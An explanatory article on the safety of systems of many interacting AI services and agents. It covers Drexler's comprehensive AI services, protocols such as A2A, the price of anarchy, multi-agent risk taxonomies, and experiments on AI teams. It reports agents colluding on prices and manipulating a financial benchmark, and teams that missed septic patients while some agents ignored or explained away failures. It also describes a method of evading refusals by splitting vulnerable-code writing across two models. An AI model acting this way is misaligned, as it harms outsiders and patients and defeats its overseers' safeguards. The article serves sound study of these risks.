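# Safety of distributed AI services with many interacting decision-makers

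## What is a system of AI services, and will advanced AI take that form?

An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task for a user or another system, such as translating a document, quoting a delivery price, or screening a payment for fraud. Companies increasingly connect these services so that the output of one becomes the input of the next, and many decisions along the way take effect before a person looks at them. Research on the safety of distributed AI services covers what can go wrong in these systems, even when each part works as its developer intended, and who can prevent it.

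For much of its history, AI safety research concentrated on the danger that a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, might come to pursue goals its makers never wanted. A system of many AI services raises other problems, closer to those of markets and institutions. The importance of these problems depends partly on the form advanced AI takes, which researchers have disagreed about since at least 2019.

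### Agents, principals and protocols

The idea of a service comes from software engineering, where the customer may be a program. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) uses the word for any task performed for a client, human or computational. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on the world through tools, such as a web browser or a company's stock database. The categories overlap, since an agent that books one trip and then stops has provided a service. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents or services. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Two agents in one transaction often have different principals, such as a buyer and a seller.

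Agents from different companies need shared conventions before they can do business. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient. Its manager agent reads the inventory through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an AI application to tools and data, and contacts suppliers' agents through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Each supplier publishes an agent card, a structured description of what its agent can do, how to reach it and what security it requires. The order then becomes a task with its own identifier. The supplier's agent can report progress, suggest a substitute for an ingredient that has run out, or pause until it gets more information or an authorisation. Once the manager agent has chosen a supplier, the Universal Commerce Protocol structures the checkout, and a payment protocol,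 AP2, carries verifiable proof that the restaurant authorised the purchase.

The restaurant's agent sees only the card of the supplier's agent and the state of the task. It doesn't see the private information the supplier's agent may reason over or the internal tools it may call. This makes it easy to connect agents whose makers have never met, but it also means that no participant has a full view of the transaction.

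Programs can also pay each other per request. The Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* describes how this works under the x402 protocol. A server answers a request with the web's "payment required" status code and its terms, the client sends back a signed authorisation, and the server reports that the payment has settled. The exchange itself requires no human involvement, though the paying organisation can add it.

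These conventions are new and spreading quickly. Google launched A2A in April 2025, IBM's competing protocol merged into it that August, and the first stable version appeared in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now maintains it. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that enterprises were using it in production within the first year. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) notes that common standards could make it easier to combine agents from different providers without custom connections. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rival AI companies were working together on agent protocols. Consumers are starting to use agents too. In *AI agents are shopping like never before*, Roberts (2026) quotes Mastercard's head of product calling the arrival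 of personal agents such as Meta's Muse a "turning point" for commerce.

A group of agents can have an ability that none of its members has alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a request for a financial analysis report. Agent A, the orchestrator, sends Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in parsing documents, extracts revenue, net income and other figures from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses those figures and the market context to work out the trends. Agent A then writes the summary. In this example, none of the four could have produced the report alone. The group's ability depends on the connections between the agents as well as on the agents themselves. Without the link from C to D, D would not get the figures it needs and the group could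 not produce a useful report.

### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Drexler's January 2019 report, published at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a growing pool of task-focused systems that together cover everything a general intelligence could do. He was arguing against the familiar picture in which one AGI agent rewrites its own code, grows far more capable than people and then steers the world towards a goal.

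Drexler's argument starts from a definition of general intelligence as the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. When people learn to program, they themselves change. A computer program, however, can build another program that has the new capability and remain unchanged itself. General AI can therefore be a service that develops new services, and no single system has to embody it.

Automated AI research drives the growth in capabilities. If advances in AI let people gradually automate all human tasks, people will also gradually automate the human tasks that remain in AI research. Better AI tools then speed up the development of even better ones. This recursive improvement is also central to the older picture of advanced AI, but here it happens through a development process with many separate steps that people can inspect, in which stable systems build other stable systems.

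Drexler also had practical reasons to expect AI development to stay separate from use. A translation service gains nothing from being able to develop AI itself. He used self-driving cars to illustrate central development. A fleet of N cars gathers experience N times as fast as one car, and a central developer can train on all of it, which divides the cost per car by N. If a car must ask a human for advice whenever it first meets a common situation, the burden might be intolerable for a single car but is small for a large fleet that shares its lessons. Developers can also test updates before releasing them.

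To explain how narrow services could together handle a general range of tasks, Drexler pictured all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together and each service covering a region. Neural networks already represent words, images and products as lists of numbers, and computers can search millions of these lists for the nearest match in milliseconds. A system could in principle use the same method to route a new task to the closest service. If no service covers the task, a slower service that uses more resources trains a new system to do it, backed by an even slower service that does AI research. The user sees all of these services as one assistant.

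Drexler thought the case for expecting the whole pool of services to behave like one enormous agent was "extraordinarily weak". A group of rational agents need not maximise a single goal, and its members may compete with and criticise one another. He also argued that customers, firms and armies want cars driven, theorems proved and opponents disarmed, and that none of this requires a machine with open-ended goals of its own. The structure has safety benefits too. Engineers can test parts separately and together, limit what information each part receives, and use some systems to check others. Drexler believed they could keep these systems from colluding.

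In the report, Drexler said that AI development was already moving toward the services model, and he recommended that developers keep to it. The forecast and the advice are easy to confuse when judging whether he was right.

He did not consider the services world safe. His fourteenth chapter lists several ways in which it could go badly:

- People could use powerful development services to build exactly the dangerous, self-modifying agents that the model makes unnecessary. Elsewhere in the report Drexler expects that someone will do so unless others actively prevent it.
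- Malicious users would gain new means of doing harm, though defenders would gain as well.
- Useful applications would disrupt business models, employment, privacy or military security, since one person's service may be another's threat.
- Seductive services could please the people they harm, as addictive games and filter bubbles already do.
- Coupled services could together develop agent-like behaviour that nobody designed.

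Only the last item concerns interactions between services, and Drexler gives it one paragraph and calls for further study. Even there, he is looking for a hidden agent that might emerge from the interactions. He hardly discusses failures that involve no such agent, such as a market crash or services blocking one another.

### What language models changed

Within about two months of the report, OpenAI published GPT-2, an early large language model. Looking back in 2023, Drexler judged that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, but that the technology had since diverged far from anything he had anticipated. He had pictured specialised systems for specialised services, but a single general technology now translated, summarised, wrote code and answered medical questions.

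He made substantial concessions. One of his 2019 arguments was that putting every capability into one system would be needlessly complex, but language models showed how one system could have broad functionality, which he said weakened the argument "significantly (but not decisively)". General agents also looked more directly accessible than he had thought, and he now expected people to build them. He worried, too, that a model able to imitate many human characters could imitate a malicious one. But he also observed that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions. He still knew of no persuasive argument for building powerful unitary agents.

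*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* uses invented figures to illustrate the economics of the change. Suppose that training a system from scratch costs $1 trillion for each task in the economy. Automating a hundred tasks then costs $100 trillion, and companies proceed slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. Suppose instead that a general model costs $999 billion and that adapting it to each task costs a further $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but a hundred tasks cost only $1.099 trillion. In that case, little automation would happen before the general model exists, and a great deal would happen soon after. The essay also notes that generality comes in degrees, so the increase may be steep rather than sudden.

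Because of these costs, few firms can train the best general models, so an economy of many services would depend on a small number of suppliers. Most services would also be built on the same few base models, so a flaw in one model could appear throughout the economy at once. The essay counters that a few suppliers are easier to control than thousands, and considers this benefit roughly equal to the risk. That conclusion seems hasty, because control over the suppliers helps only if somebody finds the flaw before copies of the model spread.

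According to the essay, running costs would give firms a reason to specialise even if one model could do everything. A large general model is expensive each time it answers, so after adapting it to a task, a firm will want to compress it as far as acceptable performance allows. A model used for translation can be compressed a lot, but one doing the work of a chief executive might not be compressible at all.

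### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues build on the same consideration in their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, which holds that general capability may appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI, before it appears in any single system. They argue that for the great majority of tasks, the most capable model's extra quality doesn't justify its extra cost, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialised one might still cost slightly less. Demand would therefore support countless specialised agents, along with software that routes each job to a suitable one.

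Agents specialise because of their scaffolding as well as cost. Scaffolding is the instructions, tools and fixed procedures that developers add to a model to suit it to a certain field. Scaffolding that helps with legal documents may make the agent worse at chemistry. Agents built on similar models can therefore have complementary skills, which a network can combine if the agents can find and talk to each other. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of standard protocols for this interaction may matter as much for general capability as progress in the agents' own skills. While agents are hard to connect, the network stays sparse. If standards make connecting them almost effortless, the network could grow denser faster than anyone builds safeguards for it.

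In Drexler's model, services come out of an engineering process whose designers know what each part is for. A patchwork AGI could instead form with no designer, and people might not recognise it at once. It could grow gradually as agents with new skills join, or suddenly, when somebody introduces an orchestrator that is better at distributing work. It might also have no central orchestrator, with agents buying skills from one another. People could be part of the system too, supplying legal standing, trusted relationships or physical labour, perhaps without knowing what the whole system is doing. To keep such a system safe, the paper proposes controlled markets for agents with several layers of safeguards.

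The case for this hypothesis rests on an argument about incentives and an invented example, with no measurement of any network's general ability. One of its premises has dated quickly. The paper stated in December 2025 that most models managed software tasks of less than three hours, but a year later the strongest ones often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The more a single model can do, the fewer gaps there are for a network to fill. The definition is also a problem. If human participants count as components, then an ordinary company with human staff and a few AI tools can already do whatever people routinely do, and the threshold becomes meaningless. The hypothesis is more convincing as a warning that testing each agent separately could miss what a network can do. That warning holds if the network can do more than any of its members alone, whether or not it counts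 as AGI.

### Why a general agent might win anyway

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, accepted much of Drexler's forecast. He thought AI services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single superhuman AGI existed. He had doubts about what would come next because he saw a dilemma: powerful services are hard to make individually safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that could compete with a unified agent.

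Ngo argued that many tasks do not divide neatly into separate services. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and reading, and revise it as he wrote. It is hard to say how an "understanding" service would pass that impression to an "essay-writing" service. Ngo allowed that an advanced system might have modules, but he thought modules whose roles and connections people must specify, or even comprehend, would be less competitive than modules that a training process shapes freely. Humans also use much the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If a hundred services all need those faculties, it is more efficient to build them once, in a single system that also learns new tasks quickly. That system would look like the AGI that safety researchers feared from the start.

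Another objection is that, even if services come first, the system that coordinates them might itself be the dangerous agent, because combining services for unfamiliar tasks takes broad knowledge of the world and long-term planning. The pursuit of efficiency would also push people out of the process. A chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI system's advice or another's execution has no function left, and the systems might merge into one that somebody instructs to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

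Ngo concluded, with less confidence than in his other claims, that technical researchers should keep working mainly on unified agents. Such agents seemed to him more likely than services to cause a catastrophe, and large risks are easier to reduce. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, whereas cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes four and a half. The argument assumes that the two risks are separate. If a unified agent would arise out of a badly coordinated pool of services, as Ngo's own overseer might, then work on the pool reduces both risks.

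Drexler proposes to solve the coordination problem by dividing the coordinator's work among people and several AI systems. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a recent restatement of his view, he compares the task to a space programme. Several AI systems propose competing plans and criticise each other's proposals, people choose among the plans with AI advice, and specialised systems carry out limited pieces of work within set budgets while others monitor the results. No component needs an open-ended goal, because each has only a limited assignment to finish on time. In 2019 he argued that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions to AI systems.

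This shows that a safer arrangement is possible, but it doesn't answer Ngo's question of whether anyone will pay for it when a faster one is available. Even the sympathetic guide *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists, among the questions Drexler leaves open, when people would still want agents and what to make of very large models that only a few companies can afford.

### How the forecasts look in late 2026

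As of late 2026, the strongest models are generalists, and developers often run them in large teams of agents. Neither side of the old argument quite predicted this combination.

Ngo's account of the components has held up better than Drexler's. Training on broad data produced the shared faculties Ngo described, and engineers did not build general ability by joining a translation module to a planning module. Drexler's account better matches how people use the models. Orchestrators give limited assignments to subordinate agents, and companies sell access by the request. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* counts the spread of systems with many components as confirmation of his view. Price also matters. Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, quotes the company Noeri's finding that a small model directing a team of other models and tools can outperform the leading models at lower cost.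 This finding supports the patchwork hypothesis, though one company's result does not settle which arrangement will be cheaper across the economy.

It is unclear whether a thousand copies of one model are many decision-makers or one. Copies share their training, so they also share habits and blind spots. If they share instructions and memory as well, they may be better described as one agent in many places, and the argument for Drexler's diverse and mutually critical services is then much weaker. But copies can still differ in ways that matter for a transaction. The restaurant's agent and the supplier's agent might run on the same model yet have different principals, different private information and opposite interests in the price. Giving copies different roles, permissions and budgets can produce specialisation that once seemed to require separately trained systems.

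Advanced AI has partly taken the form of a system of services. Its parts are arranged much as Drexler described, but they are far more general than he expected. A great many decisions now depend on how AI systems treat one another's outputs, and that would stay true if a single supplier's model came to run most of those systems.

### Safety of the parts and safety of the whole

Component-level safety is the safety of one AI system, which its developer can test and improve in isolation. System-level safety is the safety of what many AI systems, people and institutions do together. Tomašev and colleagues observe that most existing methods work at the component level. Developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers or on a written set of principles, and they read its intermediate reasoning for signs of problems. These methods all assume there is a particular model to train or examine.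 Tomašev and colleagues argue that making a network of agents safe is more like governing an institution than instilling values in one mind, and that responsibility is hard to trace because each outcome has many contributors.

Safe components do not guarantee a safe system, nor does a safe system require every component to be safe. Drexler has long argued that a system can be trustworthy even when some of its components are not, if independent checks catch faults before they do damage, much as audits can protect a company from a dishonest clerk. He also noted in 2019 that engineers who cannot interpret a component's internals may still see clearly what the system does, because they can watch what passes between components. However, the combined system may still do harm even if every component passes its tests.

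The financial report shows why testing the combination is difficult. The developer of Agent C can check that it extracts figures correctly, and the developer of Agent D can check that it computes trends correctly. But if C reports revenue in thousands and D treats the figures as millions, the report will be wrong by a factor of a thousand even though both agents meet their specifications. A single company that owned all four agents would probably find the error in a trial run. If Agent A instead picks its partners from published agent cards when the request comes in, it may assemble a group that nobody has tested together.

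## Can services that are each safe make up an unsafe system?

A system can also cause harm when it has no errors, unlike the faulty financial report, which contains an error that a test could find.

Suppose that ten AI services each work for one user, and that all ten use the same booking site. Each request benefits the service's own user by 10, but it also slows the site down, which harms each of the ten users by 2. Sending a request therefore leaves the service's own user better off by 8. This holds whatever the other nine services do, because their requests harm that user equally whether or not the service sends its own. So every service sends one request, and each user gains 10, loses 20 and ends at minus 10. If no service had sent a request, every user would have stayed at 0.

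No service has disobeyed its user or made a mistake. Each request benefits the user whose service sent it by 10 but does 20 of harm in total, 18 of it to the other users. Harm like this, to people who took no part in the decision, is an externality.

Testing one service would not reveal the problem. A service running alone on the site earns its user 8. With four services running, each user gains 2. With five, nobody gains, and with six or more, everybody loses. A developer could run a successful pilot with four users, release the same software to ten, and make all of them worse off. A safety test shows how a service behaves under particular conditions, and when many services run together, each is part of the conditions the others run in.

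*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, describes two ways safe components can form an unsafe system, both taken from the computer scientist John Rushby. The components may interact in a way nobody anticipated, or they may behave unexpectedly through a known connection. Confusing thousands with millions in the financial report is a failure of the second kind. The ten services are an example of the first. They affect one another only by slowing down the same site, and a developer looking for links between them might find none because they never exchange a message.

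### The price of anarchy

In game theory, the price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when everyone chooses separately. It is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable cost, where an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. A value of 1 means that the group loses nothing by choosing separately. The definition uses the worst equilibrium because a system may have several, and a guarantee should hold for whichever one occurs. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the ratio in 1999, according to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019), but the observation that separate choices can leave a group worse off goes back at least to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920.

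*Resource Augmentation* (2020) works through Pigou's example, in which one unit of traffic travels between two places connected by two roads. The main road always takes one hour. The side road takes x hours when a share x of the traffic uses it, so it is faster than the main road unless everyone uses it, and even then it is no slower. Every driver therefore ends up on the side road, and the average journey takes one hour.

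To find the lowest achievable cost, let a share x take the side road and the rest take the main road. The average journey time is then

(1 − x) × 1 + x × x = 1 − x + x².

The average travel time is smallest where its slope, −1 + 2x, is zero, at x = 1/2. Half the drivers then take an hour and half take thirty minutes, for an average of 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

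The better split doesn't last because any driver on the main road could save half an hour by switching. Each switch slows down everyone already on the side road, and the driver who switches doesn't consider that delay. This is the same externality as on the booking site.

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that 4/3 is also the upper limit for road networks of any size, if the travel time on each road rises in a straight line with traffic. Real losses may be smaller. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites an estimate for Singapore that puts an upper bound on the ratio between 1.11 and 1.22. But the 4/3 limit no longer holds when delays rise more steeply. If the side road takes x¹⁰ hours, it stays fast until it is nearly full, and a planner who kept about a fifth of the drivers off it could cut the average to 0.28 hours. Drivers choosing for themselves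 would still all take it and spend an hour each. The ratio is then about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the power rises.

The steep case is more relevant to AI services because queues at a server grow sharply as it approaches capacity. *Resource Augmentation* shows that, in a standard model of such queues, doubling the capacity of every link makes uncoordinated traffic perform at least as well as perfect central planning did on the original network. This partial remedy is an expensive way to avoid coordination, but it may sometimes be the easiest.

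The ratio is also undefined when the lowest achievable loss is zero, as it is for the ten services. The users' combined loss, which is 100, is a more useful measure there.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The booking site shows one kind of failure. The broadest attempt to list the others is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by more than forty researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation. It sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' goals agree.

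Miscoordination occurs when agents have compatible goals but act in ways that don't fit together. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The researchers created the clash on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such clashes are, but it shows that making each part better at its own job can make the combination worse.

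Conflict is the failure to cooperate because the agents' goals differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for the others. This includes war, but also their example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Diners could always have done this by telephone, but it was too much trouble. Many ordinary arrangements work only because people have limited time and patience, and agents may remove those limits before anyone notices that they mattered. In simulations, language models sharing fisheries and pastures have caused a similar problem by depleting them.

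Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms outsiders. In Germany, for example, drivers were harmed when petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms and margins rose. Nobody has to program agents to collude, since they may learn that it benefits them.

### How the failures start

Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors to explain how these failures happen. The factors overlap, and most can lead to more than one kind of failure.

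Two of them concern what agents can know and promise. Information asymmetries arise when one agent knows something that matters to another and has a reason to hide or distort it. Shearer and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to make a profit in a simulated market, and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other participants about market conditions. Commitment and trust problems arise when agents cannot make believable promises and so miss deals that would have helped both sides. However, the ability to make believable promises also lets an agent make believable threats. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders could no longer order one. It worked as a deterrent because it was hard to stop, which would also have made a false alarm very dangerous.

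Other factors come from the connections between agents and from how agents change over time. Network effects can turn small faults into large ones. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether it could still answer factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The average loss was only about 6% per step, which an editor checking a single rewrite might well accept.

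A system can become unstable when its agents keep reacting to one another. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. Suppose one program always charges 20% more than its rival, and the rival always charges 1% less than the first. Each rule is harmless alone, but together they raise both prices by almost 19% a round, so a $50 book passes $24 million after 76 rounds.

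Selection pressures work more slowly. Developers and users keep the agents that do well and drop the others, so traits that help agents do well can spread even if nobody wants them. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of language models play a repeated cooperation game over several generations, in which later agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Anthropic's Claude kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Groups of OpenAI's GPT-4 began at around 70% and declined, and groups of Google's Gemini often stayed below 60%. Models of similar ability thus ended up with very different cooperation rates under the same selection process, though the ranking is of little interest now that these models are old.

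The last two factors concern what a group can do that its members can't. In emergent agency, which Drexler also warned of, a group acquires goals or abilities of its own. For example, a swarm of simple robots modelled on termites can build large structures with no central plan. As of February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no such case among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk, and they called their discussion of emergent agency speculative.

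Multi-agent security covers attacks that become possible because there are many agents. Jones and colleagues (2024) split the job of writing vulnerable code between a capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker model that had lost its safeguards. Each model succeeded less than 3% of the time alone, but the pair succeeded 43% of the time. The weaker model was safe only because it wasn't capable enough to do much damage. Developers often rely on this kind of safety, which fails when somebody supplies the missing skill.

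### Where the taxonomies disagree

Kovařík, who co-wrote that report, had tried five years earlier to turn Drexler's model of AI services into a research programme. In *AI Services as a Research Paradigm*, Kovařík (2020) explains that he and his collaborators had planned to study one technical problem from Drexler's account, but found that they couldn't yet define the basic concepts or say what the problems were. The paper defines a task as a change from a starting state to one of several desired end states. It also sketches a simple model in which services take inputs, produce outputs and supply one another. Some of these services are people, because Kovařík expected even very advanced AI to remain entangled with human work. He also regarded institutions as clusters of services.

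He proposed four directions for research: formalising the problems, testing Drexler's hypotheses one by one, working out whether a system of services differs in kind from a single agent, and connecting the subject to older fields such as law. A later project of the Alignment of Complex Systems group also started from Drexler's ideas. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* describes an "AI ecosystem" in which no single agent is powerful enough to take over.

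Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, objected that Kovařík's definition of a task was too loose, because becoming supreme ruler of the world would qualify. He also thought that the research questions, which ranged from unemployment to blackmail, amounted to asking how to design a good society, and that economists and political theorists were better placed to answer them. Michael Dennis replied that asking how to design a good society was the point of the approach. He argued that societies of AI systems, like human societies, would not work well by default, and that only people who understand how AI systems interact could design rules that work on them. Both seem partly right, because an economist can explain why the ten services overload the site, but an engineer is needed to judge whether an agent will pay a fee or find a way round it.

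Darius and colleagues call a risk systemic if it can seriously impair a large part of a system or harm society's values or assets. They list seventeen such risks in seven categories. Some categories correspond to stages in a system's life. Start-up risks come from early decisions that later ones repeat, and exit risks come from agents that lose trust and leave.

A scenario about the welfare state illustrates how one agent's mistake can spread. One authority's agent wrongly marks a citizen as high-risk. Other authorities' agents, which learned from similar data, reach the same conclusion, and each takes the others' agreement as confirmation. The citizen then faces more checks and changes their behaviour to avoid trouble, which the agents treat as suspicious. The scenario is a projection, but it draws on real systems such as SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection program that authorities used only in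 poor neighbourhoods. Even if the projection is wrong, ten agents that share one source of evidence provide little more evidence than one agent.

The two taxonomies overlap a good deal but would classify some cases differently. Hammond and colleagues count a failure between two agents however small the damage, while Darius and colleagues count it only if the harm could spread widely. Darius and colleagues also treat tacit collusion as one way of forming a harmful coalition, along with echo chambers and small groups that steer larger ones. Hammond and colleagues give collusion its own class because it is the only failure in which the agents succeed in cooperating. Kovařík's programme is the broadest of the three because it covers the unemployment that services might cause as well as the ways they might fail.

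Both taxonomies have overlapping categories. The ninth risk on the German list, "lack of system-level safety", also describes most of the other sixteen. Hammond and colleagues warn that their seven factors are incomplete and overlap. Their division by goals is more useful for preventing harm because it helps identify the remedy. Agents with the same goals mostly need a way to communicate, while agents with different goals need an incentive to show restraint.

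### Would better-aligned agents avoid these outcomes?

Readers might expect an agent that understands all this to foresee the trouble and avoid it. The ten services could instantly work out that they are heading for minus 10. Why would they go ahead if they are on their users' side?

The answer depends on which goals each service is aligned with. Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* distinguishes direct goals, which are those of the system's operator, from social goals, which include the effects on everyone else. Ten services with social goals would send no requests, because each request causes losses of 20 and brings in 10. They wouldn't need to be perfectly impartial, since a service would have no reason to send a request if it gave other users' losses 4/9 of the weight it gives its own user's. But whatever the other services do, a service with social goals leaves its own user 8 worse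 off than one that considers only that user, so users who can choose have a reason to switch to the second kind.

The objection is largely correct for miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues expect these failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another. If all the agents want the same outcome, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since none has a reason to lie or deviate. One message would have cleared a path for the ambulance. This method still fails when there is no time to send a message or when the agents don't realise they need to coordinate.

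The ten services can't avoid the bad outcome just by predicting it. Even with perfect foresight, each service would still leave its user 8 better off by sending than by holding back. This would be true even if the other nine promised not to send.

An enforceable agreement does help. Suppose every service hands over a deposit of 9 and loses it if it sends a request. Sending a request would gain a service 8 but lose it the deposit of 9, so even a selfish service holds back. This requires someone who can see which services sent requests and can keep the deposits of those that did. The agreement also works best if everyone joins. If only six of the ten services join, their users end up at minus 8, which is better than minus 10. But the users of the four services outside the agreement end up at plus 2, so every service would prefer to be outside.

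Whoever runs the shared system can sometimes get the same result by changing its rules. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) shows that making roads slower can reduce the total time drivers spend on them. In Pigou's example, a barrier that closes the side road once half the traffic is on it would produce the best split, even though drivers would still act selfishly.

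AI agents may also have ways of cooperating that people lack. An agent facing a copy of itself might reason that the copy will choose as it does. Ten services that all reasoned like this would compare 0 with minus 10 and send nothing, without any agreement. Only some decision theorists accept this reasoning, though, and copies that work for different users under different instructions may not choose alike. In principle, agents could also inspect one another's code before making a deal, but Hammond and colleagues found that this had no practical applications yet.

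Private information is a harder obstacle because the problem comes from the agents' loyalty to their principals. Suppose a buyer's agent can make one final offer for a part worth 80 to its principal. It believes the seller's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be 20 or 60. An offer of 60 always succeeds and gains 20. An offer of 20 succeeds half the time and gains 60, for an average of 30. So the agent offers 20, and half the time the two sides lose a sale that would have been worth 20 to them together. The seller's agent can't solve this by saying its limit is 60, since a seller with a limit of 20 would say the same. Making either agent more intelligent doesn't change the calculation, but the sale would go through if the agents had a trustworthy way to verify one another's limits.

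There are also outcomes that no participant could foresee. The restaurant's agent has no information about the thousand other orders a supplier's agent may be handling. In simplified models of learning, erratic behaviour becomes the norm as the number of agents grows. Hammond and colleagues knew of no such behaviour in the leading AI systems of early 2025.

Enforceable agreements can solve this problem for the parties while harming people outside the agreement. Suppose the ten services are sellers and each request is a price cut. A cut wins its seller 10 in new business but costs each of the ten sellers 2 by pushing prices down, so they all cut and all lose money. A binding promise not to cut prices would help the sellers just as the deposit helped the booking site's users, but their customers would pay higher prices. The ten agents face the same payoffs in both cases, so an agent that considers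 only the people it works for cannot tell a useful agreement from a cartel.

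## What has happened when many AI agents worked together?

The ten services overload their booking site because of the payoffs, and anyone can check the result with arithmetic. Agents built on language models are harder to predict. They can talk to each other, misread a message or leave a job unfinished, so researchers have to run a group of them and see what it does. They usually compare the group with a single agent that does the whole job alone.

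### Teams with a shared goal

In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that agents that behaved well individually could act badly as a team, even though they worked for one principal and had nothing to compete over. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*.

In one of their tasks, agents had to write a program that reads hospital records and decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to make the program catch at least 95% of septic patients at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them septic, so catching 95% meant treating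 at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, that costs 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which to favour.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a team of nine agents with a single agent given the whole task. In the team, a project manager split the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, after which the manager and coders could not message each other. Every agent in a comparison ran on the same Claude model, and the researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five models.

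With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 septic patients than the single agent did, a gap of 59 percentage points in the share caught. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

These figures suggest that more capable models make worse teams, but results from a second task suggest the opposite. The agents built a program to recommend 50 of 90 news articles. It was supposed to attract many views and avoid misinformation, but the most popular articles were mostly false. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some of them for clients who wanted help with predatory lending or evading sanctions. Opus 4.1 had a clear gap, and most of the other models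 had smaller ones. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or even from the same team's behaviour on a different task.

The single agent is a debatable standard because it also had to sacrifice one goal for the other. A program that treated everyone would catch every septic patient and get a perfect safety score, at $4,000 per patient. The gap measures how far the team's priorities moved from those of the model working alone. If that shift means missing cases of a fatal illness, it seems fair to call it a safety problem.

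### Diffusion of responsibility

People in a group are often slower to help in an emergency than a person alone, because each can leave it to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for it in the sepsis task by having another Claude model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed sick patients, and tried to fix it. The model had to support each finding with a quotation.

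With Mythos Preview, teams did all of these things less often than single agents. A coder could finish its own part without running the whole program. Some agents that saw the failures ignored them, explained them away or left them to another agent. This is partly a side effect of good behaviour. Developers train agents to stay within their instructions, and an agent that rewrites other people's files without being asked can also do damage.

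Averaged over the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. Adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 4 points, so these behaviours accounted for 84% of it. They accounted for only 16% in the news task, so the teams there must have gone wrong mostly for other reasons. The researchers assigned agents to teams at random but could not assign them to test or not, so in runs with more testing, the agents may also have been more careful in other ways.

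Srinivasan and colleagues tried several obvious remedies that did not reliably close the gap. They gave the team a group chat and added reviewers, some of whom were told to consider the safety of the whole system. They also told every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, and in another version told coders to report their concerns to the manager. The group chat helped Mythos Preview a good deal on the sepsis task but did not help Opus 4.6.

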